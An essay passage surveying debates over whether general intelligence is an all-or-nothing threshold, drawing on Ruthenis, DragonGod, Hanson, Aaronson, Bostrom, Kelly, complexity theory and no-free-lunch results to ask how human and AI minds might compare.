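In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the dangers of AI on the online forum LessWrong, applied the idea of a threshold to intelligence. He argued that general intelligence is "binary", meaning that a system either has it or lacks it, and that a system that has it works in a qualitatively different way. This is why he expects safety methods developed on present AI systems to fail on an AGI.

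Ruthenis starts with two analogies. Turing-completeness shows that an important ability can be all or nothing, and probability theory shows that there may be only one correct way to do something. For the second, he relies on a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who asked how a reasoner should attach numbers to beliefs. Jaynes required, among other things, that two valid ways of working out a number give the same answer. From a few such requirements, he derived the ordinary rules of probability. Ruthenis suggests that the structure of the world may constrain general intelligence just as tightly.

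But the analogy with probability also gives a reason to expect variety. No person or program follows the rules of probability exactly, because the calculations soon become too long to carry out. The rules can be approximated in many ways, some more accurate than others. So even if general intelligence has only one ideal form, real minds could differ in how close they come to it and in which shortcuts they take.

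Ruthenis then claims that people can model any mathematical object and can bundle complicated objects into simpler ones. A long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. Each bundle follows its own rules, much as a ball behaves differently from the particles in it, and people master those rules too. If everything in the universe has a mathematical description, he argues, people can comprehend all of it, and their limited memory is only a quantitative obstacle. This is close to Deutsch's conclusion and leaves the same gap between carrying out a computation and understanding it.

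He also claims that any generally capable agent would need this same ability. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to use simplified models. It can't know in advance what it will have to model next, whether particle physics or geopolitics, so it must be able to model anything. I think this proves less than he claims. A honeybee is also much smaller than its world, and it manages with what it knows about flowers, landmarks and the position of the sun. The argument applies only to an agent that must cope with everything, and that requirement already implies being able to model everything.

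Under the post, the commenter cfoster0 objected that computers have been Turing-complete for decades. Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite. A system needs it to build models of situations it has never met, but it also needs a planning algorithm that can use whatever model it builds. He reserves the term "general intelligence" for the planner. An animal that tastes a new fruit simultaneously learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it. A person can decide what to do without that experience. If you had completely forgotten tic-tac-toe and were given the rules and an hour to think, you could work out that the centre square is a good one to take, and you would then easily beat an opponent who moved at random.

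Ruthenis says that the planner's all-or-nothing character is "inherited" from Turing-completeness, but that doesn't follow. Having a piano is all or nothing, and you need one to play, but people play at every level from dreadful to superb. It is also easy to write a planner that accepts any game, since it can just read the rules and pick a legal move at random. A planner is valuable when it chooses good moves, and programs can be better or worse at that.

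Programmers have built systems that do much of what Ruthenis describes. Since 2005 they have held contests in general game playing, where each program gets the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. James Clune's program, which won the first contest, analysed the rules to work out which features of a position were likely to matter, but nobody considered it an AGI. Ruthenis could reply that the organisers had already done the difficult part by describing each game in a formal language. The crucial step would then be turning a messy situation into a usable model, and he has given no reason to think that this step is all or nothing.

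### Honeybees and people

In *Why do people think humans are stupid*, another LessWrong post, DragonGod says that the median human is qualitatively closer to the best possible finite superintelligence than to a honeybee. People who worry about superintelligence often say instead that it would be to us as we are to ants. DragonGod thinks that somewhere between honeybees and humans there was a shift to a "universal learner", which can learn anything that any mind can. On this view, a superintelligence might think faster and hold more in memory, but it wouldn't be more powerful in the way that a Turing machine is more powerful than a finite automaton.

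One problem is that the theory of machines, taken strictly, puts people and honeybees at the same level. A brain, like a laptop, has limited memory, which makes it a finite automaton. To separate people from bees, we have to ask what each could do with more memory. A person who loses count of the a's can make marks on paper and knows how to carry on for a string of any length, while a bee can't make use of the paper.

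DragonGod gives much the same answer about ants. Perhaps an ant's nervous system could in principle run any program, but nobody can teach an ant to follow a Turing machine's rules. People can learn to, and people invented the machine. This difference is real and doesn't depend on anybody having infinite memory, but it only separates people from insects. It doesn't follow that a being which can learn Turing's rules can learn everything else, or that there are no further differences of this kind beyond that one. One reader pointed out that mathematicians have proved that universal Turing machines exist, and said he had never heard of such a proof for universal learners.

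Another reader asked whether people become universal learners at an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If there is a sharp line, somebody just below it must lack an ability that somebody just above it has in full. Otherwise the ability comes in degrees, and some other mind might have more of it than the cleverest human. Deutsch would say that every healthy person is above the line, which avoids awkward comparisons between adults. But children raise the same problem, because a newborn can't follow Turing's rules and most ten-year-olds could, but parents don't notice a particular day when the ability appears.

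Ruthenis can explain gradual differences without giving up his threshold. He thinks minds with the same general algorithm can differ in how much computing power they give it, how often they use it, whether they let instincts override it, and how skillfully they direct it. In his view, people are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating. His account is consistent, but it means that variation among people is not evidence for or against his view.

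A simple model from another of his commenters shows how gradual change and a threshold can go together. Suppose that each new idea leads, on average, to *r* further ideas. A mind that starts with one idea will eventually have 1 + *r* + *r*² + ... of them, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, and 10 when it is 0.9. Even if *r* rises gradually, the sum has no limit once *r* reaches 1, and the process can then keep itself going. Ruthenis thinks a general intelligence becomes self-sustaining in roughly this way, by building new concepts out of its earlier ones. But in the model, a mind at 0.99 already gets a hundred ideas from one, so observers would see large and growing gains well before the threshold.

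### How little universality takes

Very simple systems can be capable of universal computation. Rogozhin's machine, with its four states and six symbols, is one example, and Rule 110 is another. Rule 110 consists of an endless row of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell is on if it or its right-hand neighbour was on at the previous step, unless the cell and both its neighbours were on. Matthew Cook proved, in work published in 2004, that the row can carry out any computation given the right starting pattern. A computer can also be universal with a single type of instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given place in the program if the result is zero or less. In 2019 Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed that the card game Magic: The Gathering is Turing-complete.

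None of these systems is intelligent. The computer scientist Alan Perlis warned programmers about the "Turing tar-pit", where everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy. cfoster0 suspects that cognition is similar. There may well be a threshold, but it could be so low that animals and ordinary computers crossed it long ago, and everything that matters comes after it.

cfoster0 asked Ruthenis where the threshold is supposed to be. If it is in the basic architecture, a memory combined with rules for using it is enough, and every laptop has that. If it is in the method, AI researchers have had general methods since the General Problem Solver of the 1950s, and none of them produced the leap Ruthenis expects. That leaves the content of minds, the concepts and skills people have accumulated through language and culture. He thinks this content accounts for most of the difference between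 people and other animals, and that it built up gradually.

Ruthenis answered that a general planner is useful only when it has a rich model of the world and many rules of thumb, so it would not help simple systems. He added that if general intelligence didn't need a model and rules like these, the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have succeeded. He also thinks that no species could have developed culture without the general planner. If animals already had the planner, he argued, many more of them should have something like the culture of early humans.

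This explains why seventy years of universal computers haven't produced an AGI, but it weakens his main analogy. Turing-completeness is a striking threshold because a machine needs so little to cross it, and because adding more doesn't let the machine compute anything new. If a mind needs a lot of knowledge before its generality is useful, the amount and quality of that knowledge may matter more than any single step.

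### Hanson's many tools

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence has a single key. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that intelligence consists of having many tools, none of them fully general. He thinks most of the value of the tools people use comes from the specific ones, and he sees no reason to expect mental tools to differ. He also argued that organisms and industries improve through many small changes, although academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence.

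Hanson compares people who expect one project to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry. Industry turned out to be thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson argues that intelligence likewise means being good at many tasks because you have many good mental parts, so there is no single place to improve it.

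As evidence, Hanson says that most innovation is small and that even the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly, with the largest jumps making up only a small part of the total. He also reads the research on human origins as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. Both points are compatible with a threshold, because a modest improvement can push a system past one, as happens in every one of Deutsch's jumps. Hanson told AI Impacts that he would reconsider if somebody found an important difference in architecture between human and other primate brains, or examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

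Language models count partly against Hanson's view. Engineers applied one training method to a huge amount of text and got poetry, French and programming together, without building a separate module for each. Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much less likely now. But a single training method could still produce thousands of separate tools inside the model, so he may be right about what intelligence consists of even if he was wrong about how people would build it.

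The post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* mentions that the two views could be combined by building a generalist from many connected specialists. Such a system could be very broad without a general core. It would differ from the mind Ruthenis describes only when it met a problem that none of its specialists, alone or together, could handle.

### What each side predicts

Ruthenis argues that if people were not fully general, animals would have much more varied minds. Octopuses, for example, might carry out sequences of actions that clearly benefited them, in ways we could never make sense of. The universe would also be full of processes that people found impossible to understand, not just difficult. Since we see neither, he concludes that people are fully general.

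The octopus test is a good one, but machines may already be closer to passing it than octopuses are. A commenter on DragonGod's post pointed out that AI systems can work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence better than any person can. Biologists know how engineers trained these systems, but they can't follow every step that leads to a given prediction. Ruthenis would presumably say that the calculation is just too long for human memory. He may be right, but if he can say this about any success that people can't follow, no such success could count against him.

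The two sides also disagree about the future of AI. Ruthenis expects a sharp rise in abilities once a system has a working general core, and little truly new science from AI before then. cfoster0 expects progress to continue as it has so far. Researchers once thought that logic, strategic games, language and art each required general intelligence, then found ways to automate them piece by piece. Hanson expects many small advances spread across many teams.

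These predictions are harder to test because Ruthenis thinks the inner change will come slightly before the visible one. Modern humans were hunter-gatherers for a very long time before they built cities, even though their brains were already today's size. Similarly, the general core of a new AI might at first get few resources and be overridden by older habits, making its effect on the system's behaviour "a rounding error". A smooth rise in test scores therefore wouldn't refute his theory. A sudden rise would fit it, but could also come from better data or more computing power.

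He considered giving an AI everything known up to some date and asking it to make the discoveries that came next. If the gap is short, the AI might succeed by combining existing ideas. Success across a gap from 1940 to 2020 would be convincing, but most people, whom he counts as generally intelligent, would fail the same test. He accepted that some gap in between might work, but didn't know how to find it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary tests. Strange mistakes don't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does an excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, prove that it has broad abilities. Ruthenis thinks a direct check would require looking inside the system, with tools that nobody had in 2023.

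### His view of language models

In the 2023 post, Ruthenis argued that language models were not generally intelligent, while admitting that some of their output made him nervous. In his example, a model is told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and is asked for 3 + vulpnftj. It answers 2, although it almost certainly never saw the word in training. He thinks training has given the model a ready-made procedure with a slot for a variable's name, and that more abstract procedures with their own slots account for everything else it does. On this view, a model can fill the slots in endlessly many ways but can't create a new procedure.

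He then conceded that enough of these procedures would amount to full general intelligence "in the limit", because the number of truly different types of problem might be limited. He called this an extremely inefficient way to achieve it. But if it is possible, a system can approach generality one procedure at a time, and there are intermediate stages between lacking generality and having it.

Two years later, in *A Bear Case* (2025), he was more confident. He predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI, and that in the 2030s they would be only useful tools. He thought finding the missing ideas would take perhaps five to fifteen years. One of his reasons was that a model could be very good at one task and bad at another so similar that any person who could do the first could also do the second. He took this as a sign that models solve the problems in their training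 data and others very similar to them.

Another of his reasons is hard to reconcile with his caveat. He wrote that if language models contained any seed of generality, even the crudest attempts to turn them into independent agents would have brought it out in early 2023. He meant programs such as AutoGPT, which ran a model in a loop and let it set its own next task. But he had written in his earlier post that a weak general core would have almost no visible effect on what a system does. If so, the failure of those programs can't show that the core was missing.

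Ruthenis named one development that might overturn his predictions, AI "solving" mathematics, but he expected it not to happen. He expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, probably by the end of 2025. But he called the benchmark "not that difficult", so even a near-perfect score wouldn't by itself count as "solving" mathematics, and he didn't say what would.

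## What limits of time and memory do to the analogy

Deutsch and Ruthenis both treat people's limited time and memory as a matter of quantity. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, largely agrees but has also suggested how large the quantity might be.

In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Like DragonGod, he pointed out that no machine is more powerful than Turing machines in the way that Turing machines are more powerful than finite automata. A much faster mind could outpace us, but we could still understand what it had done by replaying it "in extreme slow motion".

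Aaronson later conjectured that for every AI that can physically exist, there is a constant *k* such that a reasonably intelligent person could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times slower. He added that *k* could be something like 10²⁰. The conjecture covers only AIs that can physically exist because, like Deutsch's argument, it depends on physics. It assumes that no physical object can compute more than a Turing machine can, which Aaronson calls the falsifiable version of the Church–Turing thesis in *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*.

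If *k* is 10²⁰, one second of the AI's thought would take about 3 trillion years to play back, more than two hundred times the age of the universe.

A person computing by hand would fall less far behind present AI systems, but still too far for the exercise to be practical. A language model stores numbers called parameters and does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce each word. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore does about a trillion operations per word. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 32,000 years to produce a single word. If the model's hardware produces fifty words a second, the slowdown factor, meaning how many times longer the person takes over the same computation, is about 50 trillion.

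That factor applies to carrying out the model's computation, whereas Aaronson's conjecture is about understanding. One reader worried that the conjecture might prove too much, because a well-trained, immortal and very fast dog could run Mathematica, a program that does calculus, and nobody would say that the dog understood calculus. Aaronson could answer, as DragonGod did about ants, that people can learn to follow a rule table and dogs can't, but then universal computation would no longer be enough to support his case.

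### Polynomial and exponential cost

Complexity theory studies how long computations take, which computability theory leaves out. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that complexity theory matters more to philosophy than people assume. He thinks some differences in the time required are so large that we should treat them as differences of kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

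Complexity theorists ask how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, *n*. They call a method efficient if the number stays below some polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. Trying every way of dividing *n* people into two teams takes about 2ⁿ. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, the times would be:

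| Size of problem | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 millionths of a second | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 millionths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 millionths of a second | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer makes little difference to the last column. Since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, a machine that runs a thousand times faster can handle only ten more people in the same time. One that runs 10²⁰ times faster can handle sixty-six more. With a method that takes *n*² steps, a 10²⁰-fold speed-up would allow problems ten billion times larger.

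By this standard, universal machines imitate one another efficiently. For each step of the other machine, a universal machine has to search a fixed-length description of that machine and travel to the marked square. If the other machine runs for *t* steps, it moves at most *t* squares along its tape, so the whole imitation takes at most about *t*² steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the description. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that a universal machine with two tapes needs only about *t* log *t* steps. To imitate a million steps, that is about twenty million steps instead of a trillion. With either method, if one ordinary computer can solve a problem in polynomial time, they all can.

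Quantum computers may be an exception. The best known general methods for imitating one on an ordinary computer take about twice as long for each added qubit, the quantum unit of memory, though nobody has proved that faster methods are impossible. An ordinary computer imitating an AI that made full use of 300 perfect qubits might therefore be slower by a factor of around 10⁹⁰, far more than Aaronson's 10²⁰.

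A constant slowdown also depends on both sides using the same method. Aaronson gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, which says that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. A person sees this at once. But a standard logic-solving program, given the problem as a formula, may try one arrangement of pigeons after another. Theorists have proved that large classes of such programs need exponential time to solve it.

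Suppose one mind has a method that takes *n*² steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and another has one that takes 2ⁿ. The second is about a million times slower at *n* = 30 and more than 10²⁰ times slower at *n* = 80, so no single slowdown factor *k* covers problems of every size. If the second mind is universal, it can catch up once somebody gives it the better method, but universality doesn't guarantee that it will find the method by itself.

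### Finding an answer and checking it

Most people could confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 in a minute or so, but would take much longer to find two smaller numbers whose product is 1,591. Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Factoring a number and completing a Sudoku are both in NP. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that no such method exists, and that P is therefore smaller than NP, but nobody has proved it.

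People don't seem to be in a different class from computers. Aaronson points out that if people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, they should also be able to factor enormous numbers, and they are worse at that than computers. He allows that people might be better at problems with some higher-level structure, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But anyone who thinks so would have to explain what this structure is and why no efficient program could detect it.

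Mathematical proofs, like factors, can be much easier to check than to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer could try every string of that length, but for a thousand symbols this would take far longer than the age of the universe. Checking a written proof only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones. An AI with better ways of searching could therefore find proofs that people would never have found but could still check, provided the proofs were short enough to read. Even then, people might be sure that a proof works without understanding why, as Deutsch is with Grover's algorithm.

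### A conversation by lookup table

A machine might be able to hold a conversation without thinking. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. People usually decide that they are dealing with another mind after a short exchange, so Aaronson assumes that 10²⁰ bits of conversation is more than any judge would need. He imagines a table of every possible conversation up to that length, each with a reply that a particular person would give next. A program could then produce each reply by looking up the conversation so far.

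The lookup table would be absurdly large but finite, so even a finite automaton could use it to pass the Turing test. Since passing is therefore computable, Aaronson concludes that anyone who believes no program could ever pass has to argue that it would need too much time or memory.

Roger Penrose, who thinks that human understanding is uncomputable, had anticipated the point. He replied that a computer might produce the right mathematical statements by chance, without understanding them, but that the odds against this were enormous and the example didn't address how one decides which statements are true. Aaronson thinks this reply gives up the idea of a test that people can pass and computers can't, because Penrose now has to look inside the computer. He suggests that Penrose could have claimed instead that any program able to pass must be about as inefficient as the lookup table. There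 is no good evidence for that claim, and mathematicians have little hope of proving it when they can't yet prove that P differs from NP.

The table works because memory can take the place of computing, as *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) observes. But even short conversations require an enormous amount of memory. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers a table for conversations of a hundred words with a vocabulary of 10,000. It needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

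Some of Searle's critics argue that we find it hard to credit the Chinese room with understanding because we picture something like a giant lookup table. They say that a program small and fast enough to exist would need concepts and ways of learning and reasoning to give the same answers. Efficiency would then be part of having a mind. Aaronson finds this idea interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. He claims only that people who say machines can't pass the Turing test must talk about resources such as time and memory.

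Choi builds efficiency into the definition of intelligence, dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can give by the length of its full description. For a lookup table, this ratio shrinks towards zero as the table grows. A multiplication program of fixed length can handle ever larger numbers, so its ratio rises without limit, and Choi says such a system "knows" multiplication. A universal machine with no program scores zero, since Choi regards universality as a property of "the interpreter, not of intelligence". If that is right, two minds could both be universal and have very little intelligence in common.

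But the formula leaves out running time. A short program can play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game. It would score very well, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. Anything we would recognise as intelligent has to avoid both a table too big to build and a search too slow to finish. Unlimited time and memory remove both constraints, so they also remove much of what makes intelligence an achievement.

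### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

If a mind can be efficient in different ways, it can also surpass people in different ways. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI, described three in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, sets them out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
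- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. It need not be faster than people at the things they can do.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to define, and Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between people and other animals. According to the LessWrong discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, he accepts in a note that people can solve every computable problem by working through a Turing machine's steps very slowly. A participant therefore asked whether a quality superintelligence really differs from a speed superintelligence.

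With unlimited time, a faster mind and a mind with a better method can compute the same things. With limited time, we can tell them apart by their advantage over us. If a mind is only faster, its advantage is the same factor on every problem, but if it has a better method, its advantage can grow with the size of the problem, as it does with the pigeons. So a difference in quality need not be just a difference in speed, though this doesn't capture everything Bostrom means by quality, such as having talents that people lack altogether.

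In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) used speed alone to argue that superintelligence is at least a coherent idea. He imagined a simulation of Albert Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson thought that if it could work with equally fast simulations of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, the original humans would soon have little intellectual work left to do.

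The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that running a search a thousand times faster hardly matters when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. He argued that science advances because scientists look in the right places, and that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Aaronson answered that the simulation of Einstein would already have his talent for looking in the right places. Aaronson is right, and a fast Einstein would be formidable. But the fast Einstein would also have the original's blind spots and, as Pinker also pointed out, would have to wait for experiments. He would be the same kind of mind as Einstein in every sense except his ability profile, which would improve only where time had been the limit.

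Bostrom also claims that the three forms are alike at a deeper level. They differ in their direct reach, his term for the tasks that a system can do by itself. But each form could eventually create the others, and so carry out their tasks indirectly. In the reading group's summary, their "indirect reach" is therefore the same.

Indirect reach differs from the set of things a mind could compute or understand, because a system can build something that does a task it can't do itself. Building calculators didn't enable anyone to multiply ten-digit numbers at a glance. If engineers build a quality superintelligence, its achievements will fall within humanity's indirect reach even if no person ever understands them. The claim that different forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach is also a forecast about what each form would manage to build, and each one might fail.

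### Kelly on thinking in different materials

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks the comparison with universal computers fails in real time. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he grants that all computation is equivalent given infinite time and memory, but says no computer has either. He argues that two systems built on very different materials won't be equivalent in real time, and that in life the delay can be fatal. He concludes that the same kind of thinking requires the same kind of material, so very human-like thought would need human-like tissue, and large AIs on silicon will have minds unlike ours.

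Kelly expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that are foreign to biology, and he considers this difference the main benefit of AI. He compares it to flight, where people studied flapping wings but ended up bolting propellers to fixed ones, a design no bird has. He lists more than twenty possible minds, including a slow one with an enormous memory, a hive of clever minds unaware that they form a hive, and a quantum computing mind whose logic we can't understand.

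There is some truth in his claim about materials. A neuron needs several thousandths of a second to respond, yet a person can recognise a picture in about half a second. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out in the 1980s that this leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row, so the brain must do most of its work by using huge numbers of neurons at once. A processor can do a billion steps in a row every second. This difference helps explain why programmers first beat people at chess by having machines examine millions of positions, while a grandmaster looks at far fewer and relies on recognising patterns.

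But a difference in materials only makes imitation take more steps, and faster parts can make up for that. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's estimate that digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons. If imitating one step of a neuron took a thousand digital steps, and there were enough components to imitate all the neurons at once, the copy would still run ten thousand times faster than the brain. Nobody knows whether a thousand steps would be enough, but Kelly gives no reason to think the true number is too high. Engineers can also choose designs that do many operations at once, as a brain does, and the chips that run language models do thousands in parallel.

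Kelly's practical argument is stronger. He says that people who want human thinking can make a human in only nine months, so a faithful copy may not be worth the effort. That gives us a reason to expect different kinds of mind in practice, meaning minds with different ability profiles or mechanisms. It doesn't show that these minds could understand different things.

### Whether we could be the ants

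Kelly also questions the assumption that the limit of intelligence is as far above us as we are above ants. He asks what evidence we have that we aren't already at the maximum. He expects a limit mainly because everything else in physics, such as temperature and speed, has one. But a limit could exist and still be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is far above the speed of the fastest runners.

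A better reason the ant comparison fails is that people, unlike ants, can follow a proof, ask for an explanation and write things down to come back to later. A future AI could therefore show people a result that they could check, or teach them a method that they would then have permanently. People would keep these abilities however fast the AI became, so in this respect they wouldn't differ from it the way ants differ from people.

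In practice, we might still understand very little of what such an AI did. Suppose it thought ten million times faster than a person, which is Bostrom's figure for the components. Somebody who spent eighty years following its thoughts at human speed would get through about four minutes of them. At Aaronson's figure of 10²⁰, they would get through less than a billionth of a second. This is awkward for the conjecture, because Aaronson himself suggests that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having a method for answering questions about it in a reasonable amount of time. If understanding is similar, something that takes trillions of years hardly counts as understanding.

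People can understand a result without following every step that produced it. A student can learn in an afternoon what took physicists a century to work out, because somebody has found a short explanation. People could keep up with an AI far better than the slowdown factor implies where such explanations exist, but without them even unlimited time might not be enough. Chess may already have examples of results with no short explanation. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in a lookup table. In some positions, the winning side needs more than five hundred moves. A grandmaster can confirm that each move is legal and that the last one is checkmate, but can't see what most of the moves in between are for. There may be an explanation that nobody has found, or there may be nothing to understand beyond the list of moves.

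Aaronson has moved closer to the animal comparison, at least on ability. In the exchange with Pinker, he said the fast geniuses would run rings around people, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either". In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he listed AI that is to us as we are to chimpanzees among the possibilities that smart people take seriously. This is consistent with his conjecture, because a being that we could understand in slow motion could still beat us at everything in real time.

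### Adding hardware to a person

Deutsch responds to all these figures by saying that people could extend their own speed and memory with the technology that made the AI fast. Whether this works depends on what the extra hardware does.

Paper is the simplest case. The table of Rogozhin's small universal machine has room for only 24 rules. Someone who memorised them could run any AI, provided somebody else had written it out in the right form. At five hundred numbers to a page, the language model's 500 billion parameters would fill a billion pages. The person would apply the same rules whether the pages described a language model or a program for working out income tax, so everything that distinguishes the two would be on the paper.

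Aaronson asks in a footnote why pencil and paper should be legitimate if a computer isn't, and what the "unaided" human intellect can compute. He mentions work by Andrew Drucker, who used a collection of stock photographs to increase the memory available for mental arithmetic. People are good at recognising pictures they have seen before, so looking at the right picture can take the place of writing something down. The person still decides what to store, when to look and what to do next.

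One way to tell these cases apart is to replace the person and see what changes. If another clerk, or a motor and some switches, took over the 24 rules, the output would be exactly the same, so the clerk is a component of the AI. If a different mathematician took over a colleague's notebook, the work would probably go in another direction, so the notebook is an extension of the mathematician's thinking.

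Implants would fall somewhere between the two. Making every neuron a thousand times faster would leave a person's methods as they were, as it does for Aaronson's Einstein. A larger working memory would change more. A chess player who could hold 800,000 positions in mind might search as a computer does instead of relying on patterns. She could still be the same person, just as adults are the same people they were as children, when they could remember much less. But we could learn little from her success about what she could have understood before. If the implant came with a chess program that gave her the moves, the program would be playing for her.

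How people compare with AGIs depends on which additions we allow. If people may add anything, they can match any AI, but so could Deutsch's ape. If they may add only speed and storage, they still rely on their own methods, and whether they can match an AI depends on whether they can find or learn better methods when they need them. Finding or learning those methods can take the most computation. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist even though finding it would take exponential time.

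## What learning theory says about universal learners

Hassabis said that a general system could learn anything computable, but a learner gets only examples and has to find the procedure behind them. Results in learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions from examples, show that there are limits to what any one learner can learn. LeCun relies on the best known of these results, the no-free-lunch theorem, when he says that no intelligence can be completely general.

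### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose three kinds of mushroom grow on an island, red, brown and white, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. A function assigns one of these two labels to each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A visitor learns that the red mushrooms are edible and the brown ones poisonous. Two of the eight functions fit what she has learnt, one that labels the white mushrooms edible and one that labels them poisonous.

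Whether she guesses that the white mushrooms are edible or inedible, she is right under one of those two functions and wrong under the other. She could have seen any of four combinations of labels for red and brown, and each would have left two functions. Whatever method she uses, she will be right for one function in each pair, or four out of eight, which is also what tossing a coin would achieve on average.

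The same reasoning works with more mushrooms. If there are twenty kinds and she has tested fifteen, 2⁵ = 32 functions still fit her results, and each untested kind is edible under sixteen of them. So every method is right half the time about the cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible functions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that David Wolpert proved this for learning in general in 1996.

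Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) is about search rather than learning. A search method is like a hiker in thick fog who wants to find the lowest point in a landscape and can only check the height of one spot at a time. Averaged over all possible landscapes, every method does equally well, so always heading downhill is no better than always heading uphill. Their earlier paper, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, states loosely that if one method beats another on some landscapes, it must lose to it on exactly as many others.

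Both theorems count all possible problems equally. As a result, the visitor can't learn anything about the white mushrooms from the red and brown ones, and in nearly every landscape the hiker could face, the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average. For a finite set of landscapes, weighted equally, this happens if and only if shuffling the heights of any landscape in the set always gives another landscape in the set. A set that included the Alps would have to include every map made by cutting a map of the Alps into small squares and rearranging them. Real mountain ranges don't form such a set, and walking downhill helps a search for their low points.

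The theorem doesn't favour specialists over generalists either. A specialist beats other learners only on problems that suit it, and over all possible problems it does no better than they do.

### A sequence that defeats its learner

Another limit, which doesn't depend on averages, is that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, a computer can produce a sequence by running the program and writing down the opposite of each prediction. The program gets every digit of that sequence wrong, however much of it the program sees. If a brain can't do more than a Turing machine, as Hassabis holds, then no brain can learn every computable sequence either, and his claim is false if we take it literally.

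A second program could learn that sequence. It predicts the sequence's digits until a prediction is wrong, then copies the first program's predictions. It can therefore learn everything the first program could, plus one more sequence. But the second program fails on some other sequence in the same way. Learning programs therefore have no top level comparable to universal computers, because for every such program there is another that can learn more.

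This limit may not matter much in practice. The recipe for the defeating sequence includes a complete copy of the learner, which for a person would mean a simulation of her brain, and nobody is likely to come across such a sequence in nature. Someone who heard how the sequence worked would also understand it at once, but would still predict every digit wrong. The argument limits what a mind can learn to predict, while Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand.

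### The paper against AGI

In February 2026 LeCun set out his case against AGI in a paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The four argue that people call human intelligence general because an educated adult can do many different things and because people can train for almost any task. They think both reasons are circular, because both use what humans do as the measure of generality. In their view, people can adapt well only within the range of tasks that mattered for survival. Their examples of human limits include chess and echolocation, which bats do far better than people.

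But people also learn skills that had no part in our ancestors' survival, such as reading, calculus and flying a helicopter. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, though not as well as bats do.

The paper then sets three requirements for a useful definition of AGI: it must describe something possible, be consistent, and be testable. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Legg and Hutter's definition fails the first because it covers every computable environment. Definitions based on matching a well-educated adult fail the second because human abilities aren't general. OpenAI's definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, fails the third because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

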